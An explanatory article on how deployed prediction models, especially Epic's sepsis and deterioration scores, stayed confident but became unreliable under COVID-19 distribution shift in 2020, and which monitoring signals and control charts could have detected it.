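# Confident model failures during the COVID-19 shock of 2020, and which warning signals caught them

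## Why a model can stay confident when the world changes

A prediction model is a formula that turns facts about a case into a number. For example, it might turn a patient's temperature, heart rate and blood results into a probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or the details of a card payment into a probability of fraud. Developers fit the formula to past cases whose outcomes they know. A hospital or bank then deploys it, which means running it on new cases and acting on the scores. This depends on the new cases resembling the old ones. When they no longer do, the model faces distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to fit it and the data it now receives. Many authors call this "dataset shift" or "drift".

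In early 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic caused large shifts within weeks in hospitals, shops, banks and electricity grids, but many deployed models went on returning scores that looked as certain as before. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, describes a deployed model as a function f from inputs to predictions. The same input x always gives the same prediction f(x), so a new virus or a lockdown cannot change the score unless it changes one of the inputs. In American medicine, regulation also kept models fixed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) noted that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, required approved algorithms to stay unmodified, or "locked".

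A score of 86% therefore means that about 86 in 100 earlier cases with these inputs had the outcome. A "confident" score is one close to 0 or 1, and it doesn't show whether the past is still a good guide. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) illustrated the problem with pictures of pets in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. In their example, all the dogs in the training images are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two perfectly, so a model may learn to rely on colour alone, and it will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. They call such errors unknown unknowns, and use "known unknowns" for errors where the model's confidence was low enough to give some warning.

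### What can shift

In an input shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the same inputs still imply the same outcome. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model built on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the diagnostic logic unchanged. For a pandemic example, Feng and colleagues cite a model that identified emergency patients at high risk of hospital admission. It relied on respiratory rate and how patients arrived. The spread of COVID-19 affected both, and the model's performance dropped. An input shift can reduce performance even when the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same, because a model is least reliable on the kinds of cases that were rare in the data used to fit it.

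The outcome rate can also change, so that a condition becomes more or less common but the people who have it look the same as before. During an outbreak, any model that diagnoses the spreading disease will give probabilities that are too low if its developers trained it when the disease was rare. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that this is fairly easy to correct, because Bayes' theorem converts the old probabilities into new ones once somebody knows the new rate.

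When the relationship between inputs and labels changes, the same X implies a different Y. Many authors call this concept drift or concept shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, gives the standard pandemic example. COVID-19 altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest shift for any model that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. In practice, the inputs tend to change along with their meaning, although textbook definitions often assume that the inputs stay the same. This helps operators, because they can measure changes in the inputs.

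### An example with numbers

The following figures are invented. Sepsis affects 7% of a hospital's patients. A certain pattern of symptoms appears in 80% of septic patients and in 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, then, 70 have sepsis and 56 of them show the pattern, as do about 9 of the 930 without sepsis. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a patient with the pattern has sepsis:

(0.07 × 0.80) / (0.07 × 0.80 + 0.93 × 0.01) = 0.056 / 0.0653 = 86%

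A model that has learned this perfectly returns 86% for every patient with the pattern and 1.5% for everyone else. Now a new virus arrives and gives the same pattern to 20% of the patients who do not have sepsis. That is 186 people where there used to be 9:

(0.07 × 0.80) / (0.07 × 0.80 + 0.93 × 0.20) = 0.056 / 0.242 = 23%

Sepsis is as common as before and produces the same symptoms, but those symptoms are now more common in patients without sepsis. The model still outputs 86% for this pattern of symptoms. Correcting for a new outcome rate would not help, because the rate is still 7%.

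### Why human review can miss the case

Organisations often guard against model errors with confidence-based routing, which sends a case to a person only when the score falls in an uncertain range. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes the usual form, which has two thresholds. The system rejects cases below the lower one, accepts cases above the upper one, and sends those in between to reviewers. Suppose the band in the sepsis example runs from 30% to 70%. A score of 86% is above the band, so the system treats the patient as septic and no reviewer sees the case. The true probability is 23%, which is below the band, so with an accurate score the system would have treated the patient as not septic, also without a reviewer.

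The arithmetic behind the band is sound if the scores are perfectly calibrated, as Muric and Minton explicitly assume. For a case with score p, the chance that the automatic decision is wrong is then the smaller of p and 1 − p. This chance is highest when p is 50%, so a hospital with limited reviewers should assign them the cases with scores near the middle. At a score of 86%, the expected error rate is 14 per 100 cases. After the virus arrives, the automatic decision at that score is wrong 77 times in 100, more than the 50 in 100 expected for the most uncertain cases. Raising the upper threshold above 86% would catch these patients, but it would send reviewers 242 cases per 1,000.

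*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, distinguishes rejection for ambiguity from rejection for novelty. A confidence band handles ambiguity. One might hope that a novelty check, which flags inputs unlike anything in the training data, would catch the cases a confidence band misses.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested a check of this kind. Its frozen model predicts whether water at one point on the Columbia River will exceed 18°C, which can harm salmon, and a gate measures how far each day's inputs lie from the training data. When the model was moved to ten other river stations, the gate flagged every case, so every decision went to a human. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only under the assumption that reviewers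 never err or run out of time. The gate did detect that the setting was new, which has some value. Yu and colleagues also state that the gate isn't meant to catch a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes when the inputs themselves stay the same. It would miss the sepsis example too, because each patient with the pattern looks just like dozens of patients in the training data. Only the number of such patients is unusual, and a check on one patient at a time can't detect that.

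### Measuring how good the scores are

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the cases that score 80% have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

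A model can rank patients well and still give useless probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an ovarian cancer model that has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

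Two further measures depend on where the operator sets the threshold for action. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true. The invented hospital would find the following with any threshold between 1.5% and 86%.

| | Before the virus | With the virus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with sepsis | 7% | 7% |
| Score for the pattern | 86% | 86% |
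| Average score, all patients | 7% | 22% |
| Alerts per 1,000 patients | 65 | 242 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 86% | 23% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Sensitivity stays the same because the virus did not affect the septic patients. An AUC of 0.80 is worse than 0.90 but still far above chance, so a hospital that watched only the AUC might keep using the model even though more than three in four alerts are false. A milder version of this problem occurs in ordinary times. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of acute kidney injury models that kept ranking patients equally well while their calibration worsened.

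### Signals an operator can watch

Some rows in that table can be filled in on the day the virus patients arrive, and others only after doctors have determined who had sepsis. This is the most important difference between warning signals.

| Signal | Earliest it can move | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input statistics, such as average temperature or the mix of cases | Same day | Also moves when the model is fine |
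| Missing data: which fields staff leave empty | Same day | Reflects habits of recording as well as illness |
| Average score | Same day | Rises and falls can cancel out |
| Alert rate: the share of scored cases that cross the threshold for action | Same day | Misses changes on one side of the threshold |
| Measured error: calibration, AUC, sensitivity, positive predictive value | When outcomes arrive | Can lag by weeks or months |
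| Complaints from users | As soon as someone notices | Silent where nobody sees the failure |

Missing data matters because models often depend on what staff record, as well as on the recorded values. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats a change in when and what staff record as a distinct kind of shift. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues cite research in which, for most lab tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did. If a hospital starts ordering a test for every patient on arrival, risk scores can rise even if no one's health has changed.

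The same-day signals can also raise false alarms, so an alarm on the inputs is a reason to check the model but doesn't prove that its performance has changed. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model that predicts blood-culture results in an emergency department, over 3,035 patient visits. The share of patients whom the hospital admitted fell outside its normal range, but the model's monthly AUC stayed within its own normal range throughout.

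A lack of warnings is also weak evidence that a model still works. Suppose, in the invented example, that 41 of the 56 septic patients with the pattern stay home because they are afraid of the hospital, and 41 virus patients with the pattern take their places. The hospital still has 1,000 patients and 65 alerts, and the average score is still 7%. But only 15 of the 65 alerts are now true, which is 23% again. Counting inputs or scores could not reveal this, so someone has to find out what the patients actually had.

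Clinicians may be the first to notice when a model fails, because they have information it lacks, such as the fact that there is a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues advise them to watch for predictions that clash with their own judgement, and advise hospitals to make reporting easy. These reports will be biased toward false alerts, because a false alert interrupts someone, whereas nothing prompts staff to report a patient the model failed to flag.

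### Waiting for outcomes

Label delay is the time between a prediction and when it can be checked. It can be hours for a laboratory result, but it is 30 days for a model of 30-day survival, so a hospital could not fully check its scores of 15 March 2020 until 14 April. Feng and colleagues suggest checking in the meantime how well the same scores predict a nearer event, such as survival to five days, and treating any decline as an early warning. They accept an imperfect substitute because a false alarm does little harm in this setting.

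Outcome data can be ambiguous as well as delayed. When staff act on an alert and the patient recovers, the record does not show whether the alert was false or the treatment worked. As Feng and colleagues point out, a more effective model will therefore appear to degrade faster. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that outcomes are often costly to obtain or missing altogether, and that patients may already have been significantly harmed by the time clinicians detect the model's decline.

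### When is a change large enough to act on?

All of these signals vary from day to day. A control chart, a tool hospitals borrowed from factories, helps distinguish this variation from a real change. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2018), in *Sense and sensibility*, describe the standard version. The operator plots the signal over time, draws a centre line at its usual mean, and adds limits three standard deviations above and below (a standard deviation, or sigma, measures the typical size of the variation). The operator investigates any point outside the limits. If nothing has changed and the data follow a normal distribution, a point falls outside with probability 0.0027, which means about one false alarm in 370 points, or about one a year on a daily chart. A sudden shift of three standard deviations takes two points to detect, on average.

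In the invented hospital, which sees 1,000 patients a day, the chart for alerts is centred at 65 a day. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 8, which puts the upper limit near 89. A jump to 242 alerts would cross that limit on the first day, but viruses spread more gradually. By the time the average daily count reaches the limit, the true probability behind a score of 86% has fallen to 63%. In a hospital with 100 patients a day, the limits are wider relative to the mean, and the true probability has fallen to 40% by that point.

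The single-point rule is slow to detect small, lasting changes. A common supplement is to investigate after eight successive points on the same side of the centre line. Another is the cumulative sum chart, which adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to trigger an alarm. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, with one new patient at each time point, such charts raised an alarm five patients after the change. Real data also have seasonal and weekly patterns, and Feng and colleagues recommend modelling those and charting what remains. A drift detector automates this general idea with a statistical test that compares recent inputs or scores with a reference period and requires no outcome data.

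All of these tools existed before 2020, but their use remains patchy. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that retrospective tests are not designed to predict behaviour in changing settings, and asked the industry what should trigger a closer look at a device. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology after three workshops and a review of 87 papers, describes best practices as still nascent. It lists detecting drift among the challenges and treats how often to monitor as an open question. The report is mainly about generative AI, but older kinds of model still have the same problem.

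### March and April 2020

The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. In March and April, governments in much of the world closed schools, shops and workplaces. Hospitals postponed routine care and admitted patients with a disease that no model had been trained on. People stopped buying lunch near the office and bought groceries for the week instead, often online.

During the crisis, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that abrupt changes in what people bought had disrupted the algorithms of online shops, and that changes in consumer behaviour had also affected models for managing stock and detecting fraud. Models of the epidemic had a further difficulty, because each new policy changed both how many people fell ill and how many of them got tested. CSET judged that machine-learning systems were bad at handling such changes and, more troublingly,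 at detecting them.

Retraining was the obvious remedy, but it was often slow. Hollister, in *Here's how to check in on your AI system*, an article for the World Economic Forum that spring, pointed out that even continuously updating systems change gradually, and that learning completely new rules takes a lot of new data. Sometimes the factor that now mattered was not among the model's inputs. Hollister advised organisations to increase human oversight temporarily and to have someone who understood the business, rather than the algorithm, judge whether the old data still applied. Hollister doubted that retraining inventory models was worth the expense, since nobody could tell whether the new shopping habits would last.

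## Sepsis alerts in 24 American hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Its developer, Epic Systems, sells the health record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. During the first wave of COVID-19, the university's hospital switched off the model's alerts because there were so many. Researchers there had already measured the model's accuracy on pre-pandemic patients, and they later counted its alerts at 24 hospitals.

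### From patient record to alert

Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which means that it adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is a fact from the patient's record and each w is a fixed weight. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure favours small weights, which makes the model less likely to pick up chance patterns in its training data. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) lists the kinds of input: demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs (including temperature, heart rate and breathing rate), laboratory results (including white blood cell count), medications and procedures. Because the weights are fixed, a fever adds the same amount to the sum whether a bacterium or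 a coronavirus causes it. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations between 2013 and 2015.

The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. According to Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, the score reflects a patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours (University of Michigan, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Michigan's alerts start at a score of 6, and Epic recommends a threshold between 5 and 8.

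A threshold of 6 is low. If the score is read as a percentage probability, 94 of every 100 patients who just reach the threshold will not develop sepsis in the next six hours. A low threshold is defensible for a condition that can kill quickly, but it allows moderate changes in the inputs to set off an alert. The odds of sepsis are 2 to 98 at a score of 2 and 6 to 94 at a score of 6, so new findings that roughly triple the odds for a patient with a score of 2 will trigger an alert. Nurses and doctors see every case above the threshold and none below it, unlike reviewers under confidence-based routing.

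The inputs also include orders for antibiotics, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. Schertz and colleagues note that such an order raises the score by an unknown amount. They studied five hospitals in North Carolina from June 2019 to December 2020, using a score threshold of 8. The score reached the threshold before doctors first ordered antibiotics or a blood culture in only 20% of confirmed sepsis admissions. When the score did reach the threshold, it typically did so about an hour after that first order.

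### Accuracy before the pandemic

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it alerted on 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases.

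Of the 6,971 patients with an alert, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. Doctors were already treating many of those 843. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Epic reported much higher AUCs, between 0.76 and 0.83. Singh attributed the gap to two choices Epic made in development. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians recognised, and when.

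In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much later scores affect the AUC. They calculated it three times for 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
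| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that doctors suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test used to judge the severity of sepsis). Before doctors placed any of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Most of its apparent skill came from data on what doctors had already done.

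Epic disputed the 2021 validation, saying that the researchers had not tuned the threshold properly for clinical use, Fierce Healthcare reported. Changing the threshold would trade missed cases against false alerts, but it could not change the AUC. The threshold of 6 was also within the range that Epic recommends. Epic (2021) also cited an independent study in which its sepsis warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Both findings can be right, because an alert system might help in one hospital and not in another, depending on who receives the alerts and what they do next.

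The model was already weak before COVID-19. In a normal year at Michigan, seven out of eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

### The first wave

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected the model's scores from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020 at four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. COVID-19 reached these places at different times, so the researchers aligned the data to the first case and called the week starting with that case day 0. They applied a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

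They then compared the week starting 21 days before day 0 with the week starting 21 days after it. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, largely because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery to make room. Daily alerts nevertheless rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The alert rate, here the share of patients with an alert on a given day, rose from 9% to 21%.

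The increase continued after that. In the last week of the data, which began on day 35, there were 1,504 alerts a day, 58% more than in the comparison week before the pandemic, and the alert rate was 23%. Larger hospitals generally had an increase, but the smaller ones varied more.

Nurses at Michigan reported more alerts than they could handle, a level that Singh said "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation. The published accounts attribute the pause to the nurses' reports, and none mentions an automatic monitor that raised the alarm. The full count of alerts appeared in November 2021, 19 months after the pause, and Singh gave the nurses' reports as the main reason for doing the count.

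The pause probably did little harm. In the earlier validation, the model identified 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or about 17 a month. At that rate, a month without alerts would have deprived about 17 patients of a possibly useful warning, while sparing staff hundreds of alerts. The pandemic may have changed both numbers, but the model's small benefit made it easier to switch off than a better model would have been.

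### The weekly figures as a control chart

Wong, Cao and colleagues published weekly figures that can be used to calculate when a simple control chart would have detected the change. Over the eight weeks before day 0, used here as the baseline, the alert rate averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. The upper three-sigma limit is therefore 10.3%. The same method gives an upper limit of about 1,047 alerts a day and a lower limit of about 9,854 patients.

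| Week starting on | Patients | Alerts per day | Alert rate | Rate: sigmas from baseline | Alerts: sigmas from baseline | Patients: sigmas from baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline average | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% | – | – | – |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | +0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | +3.6 | −0.2 | −14.1 |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | +14.3 | +2.9 | −29.4 |
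| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | +26.7 | +10.5 | −31.4 |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | +32.0 | +13.2 | −32.8 |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | +32.5 | +13.8 | −32.3 |

The alert rate passes its limit in the week of day 7, but the raw number of alerts doesn't pass its own limit until the week of day 21. The week of day 7 had slightly fewer alerts than the baseline, because the hospitals were emptying even as the remaining patients became more likely to trigger one. The two-week gap is a little fragile, since the count in the week of day 14 is only five alerts short of the limit. Dividing by eight instead of seven in the standard deviation lowers the limit to about 1,039 and shortens the gap to one week.

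Each weekly point is complete only when the week ends, so an analyst charting the alert rate could have seen the signal at the end of day 13, one to two weeks before Michigan paused its alerts. A chart of the number of alerts would have shown the signal at the end of day 27, when the nurses' reports had already led to the pause or were about to.

The number of patients is the first signal to cross its limit, though only narrowly, in the week of day 0. The hospitals needed neither a model nor a chart to detect this change, because they had cancelled the surgery themselves. Whoever made that decision could have told the people responsible for the sepsis model that its case mix was about to change. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues similarly advise the committees that oversee clinical AI to coordinate with hospital leaders and flag major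 changes in practice.

This calculation relies on hindsight and pooled data. In March 2020, no one could line up 24 hospitals by their first COVID-19 case, and a single hospital's figures are noisier. The average hospital in the study had about 425 patients. If the hospitals were equal in size and their rates varied independently, the standard deviation for one hospital would be √24 (about 4.9) times that of the pool, which would put its upper limit at 15.4%. A hospital that followed the pooled average would then cross the limit only in the week of day 21, no sooner than the nurses at Michigan reacted. This is close to a worst case, because hospitals share some causes of variation, such as the winter flu season, and shared variation doesn't average out in the pool. The real delay for one hospital probably lies between this result and the pooled one. A daily chart could have been faster, but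 the published table has only weekly averages. More complex measures, such as the population stability index, would require the distribution of individual scores.

### Were the alerts wrong?

The chart shows that something changed, but not whether the model had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues, writing in July 2021, call the alerts "spurious" and say that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues, writing that November, are more cautious. They name dataset shift as a possible cause of the higher alert rate, but add that cancelled surgery and sicker patients can explain it. They also say that they did not evaluate the model's accuracy.

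Singh is an author of both papers and chaired the committee that stopped the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues use the case as a short example in a letter about shift in general and give no accuracy figures for it. They attribute the spurious alerts to changes in the patients' demographic characteristics, which would be an input shift, and also refer to the altered meaning of fever, which is a change in the relationship between input and label. Both could have happened at once, but they have different implications for whether an alert was likely to be right.

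Cancelled surgery can explain at most 5 of the 11 percentage points by which the alert rate rose. If none of the 3,525 patients missing from the daily count would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a rate of 14.4%. The rest of the rise comes from 410 additional alerts a day, which require patients whose recorded data looked worse than before.

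Such patients certainly existed. Wong, Cao and colleagues cite a study of a separate score, the Epic Deterioration Index, in which more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed transfer to intensive care. A good sepsis model should have raised more alerts for a population like that. Doctors may also have ordered antibiotics for many COVID-19 patients as a precaution, which would have raised the scores further. The researchers did not break the increase down by input, so the size of this effect is unknown.

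Whether an alert on a patient with severe COVID-19 was false depends partly on the definition of sepsis. Sepsis-3, the international definition from 2016, covers life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection, including a viral one. A widely used surveillance definition is narrower because it requires a blood culture and at least four days of antimicrobial drugs. Schertz and colleagues therefore wrote a separate definition for COVID-19 sepsis, which covered 339 of the 1,663 sepsis admissions in their study. Anyone who counts only bacterial sepsis would classify alerts on these 339 patients as errors, although 35% of them died in hospital, compared with 11% of the other sepsis patients.

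Even a correct alert could be useless, because a nurse who already knows that a patient has severe COVID-19 learns little from another alert about the same patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues also point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial sepsis, and that this response may not suit COVID-19. These problems may explain why ward staff felt the alerts were spurious, whatever their accuracy, and they were reason enough to pause the alerts.

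Kamran and colleagues cite one earlier finding on accuracy, that the model discriminated about equally well among patients with COVID-19 and among those without, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. This is evidence against the idea that the virus disrupted the model's ranking of patients. But the finding doesn't measure calibration, which can worsen even if the ranking stays accurate.

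### What data would decide

To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare patients with the same score before and during the first wave. If the hospitals simply had sicker patients, a score of 10 should have meant roughly the same risk in April 2020 as in January, and the positive predictive value should have stayed level or risen. If the link between symptoms and sepsis had changed, a smaller share of patients with that score would have had sepsis, especially among those with COVID-19.

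A fall in the AUC would not prove that the model had become worse, since sicker patients alone can lower it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that a newer version of the model has an AUC of 0.95 for less urgent emergency patients and 0.74 for those who need immediate care. Very sick patients resemble each other more, so they are harder to rank. If a hospital sends its healthier patients home, the AUC will fall even if each individual score is as good as before.

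The comparison also needs reliable outcomes. Automated definitions of sepsis depend on orders for cultures and antibiotics, and doctors may have changed their ordering habits during the pandemic. Physicians could read the records instead, which would be laborious but feasible. By a standard sample-size calculation, reviewing about 350 alerted hospitalisations from each period would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a positive predictive value of 12% from one of 6%. The reviewers should record bacterial and viral sepsis separately, so that the answer does not depend on which definition a reader prefers. They should also use only scores from before clinicians first acted, because later scores partly reflect the clinicians' own suspicions.

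Without such a comparison, the evidence shows only that the alerts became much more frequent and that the staff at one hospital could not use them, which is less than the word "spurious" suggests. The model probably became worse at picking out bacterial sepsis, since COVID-19 causes fever and rapid breathing without any bacteria, but nobody has shown by how much.

### The model since 2020

Epic replaced the model, although not every hospital has switched. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that, according to the company, work on a new version began in February 2021 and the release came in August 2022. Version 2 uses the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. It is built from gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own past patients,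 whereas version 1 came with fixed weights. Mass General Brigham, one of the four systems in the 2020 count, trained its copy on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023, when COVID-19 was no longer new.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters from 2023 to 2025 at Michigan and three other health systems. The old model ran silently, so the two could be compared directly on the same patients. The researchers set each hospital's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

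| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, range | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better on every measure at every site. Michigan had the lowest results of the four, with an AUC of 0.82 and a positive predictive value of 13%. That predictive value is close to the 12% from the 2021 validation, but Version 2 finds a much larger share of the cases. If each score is counted separately, staff at the four systems would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period and having nurses or teams screen the rest. They found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, but it could not make the remaining ones more accurate.

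The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients, or receive many more alerts, than it expected. Version 2 is also unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count yet, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard those scores. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that first hour without a blood count, so the model could give no usable warning for them. A future emergency that slowed blood tests would leave more patients without a usable warning.

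Michigan's pause was temporary. All four systems used version 1 to trigger alerts until they adopted version 2, which Michigan did in November 2024. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

Mass General Brigham was more careful about adoption. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 there on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind a federal quality measure and 0.85 for the surveillance definition. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alerts, 11% of flagged patients had Sepsis-3 sepsis, so staff would evaluate about nine flagged patients to find one case. Version 2's scores are no longer probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

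Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week to check for drift and found none. No shock comparable to March 2020 occurred during those months, so the result does not show how version 2 would perform during one.

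## A deterioration score used on patients with a new disease

In spring 2020, while Michigan was pausing its sepsis alerts, hospitals elsewhere were using another Epic model, the Epic Deterioration Index, to pick out the COVID-19 patients who needed the closest watch. The index estimates which inpatients are about to become much sicker, and Epic built it before COVID-19 existed. KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020), a digest of the day's health reporting, reported that dozens of hospitals were using the index and that many were still struggling to find out whether it worked on the new disease.

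### How the index works

Every 15 minutes, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) lists inputs including age, vital signs (blood pressure, temperature, pulse, breathing rate and oxygen saturation), nurses' assessments of consciousness and oxygen needs, and blood tests such as white cell count, sodium and platelets. The score uses only the most recent value of each input, so one new reading can change it substantially.

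*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as an ordinal logistic regression. It is a weighted sum like the first sepsis model, but its outcomes are ranked by severity. The less severe outcome is an escalation of care within 12 hours, meaning a transfer to intensive care or a call for an emergency team, and the more severe outcome is death within 38 hours.

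Epic developed the index on more than 130,000 hospital stays at three organisations between 2012 and 2016. It kept the weights private. Nobody had published an independent test of the index on any kind of patient, so hospitals had no benchmark for it even on patients without COVID-19.

### The case for using it immediately

Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), a press release from 22 April, argued that busy staff needed help choosing whom to watch. Seth Hain, a senior vice president, said the system "helps clinicians direct their attention to patients who need it most". A doctor at Confluence Health in Washington State said, "This is helping save lives." The release also said that Stanford and others were still validating the model for COVID-19, while many organisations had finished validating it and were already using it.

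In a second release on 18 May, Epic (2020) reported that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients, and that a study from six health systems had found it effective. Epic had also released an update that let hospitals measure the model's performance on these patients. Mark Pierce of Parkview Health defended acting on incomplete evidence: "you really do the best you can with the numbers you have". In over 40% of cases where a Parkview patient needed a ventilator, the index had shown a high risk more than three hours in advance. Epic presented this as a success, but more than half of these patients may have had no such warning.

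In KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine*, Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, called using the tool before it was validated "pandemic exceptionalism". Epic replied that it had validated the tool with data from more than 16,000 patients at 21 organisations, and that the tool was "not a substitute" for clinicians' judgment. In its own release, however, Epic had given those patient and organisation numbers for the tool's use, and had credited the validation study to six health systems. No journal had published research on the tool by then, although researchers at Michigan had posted a preliminary study in April.

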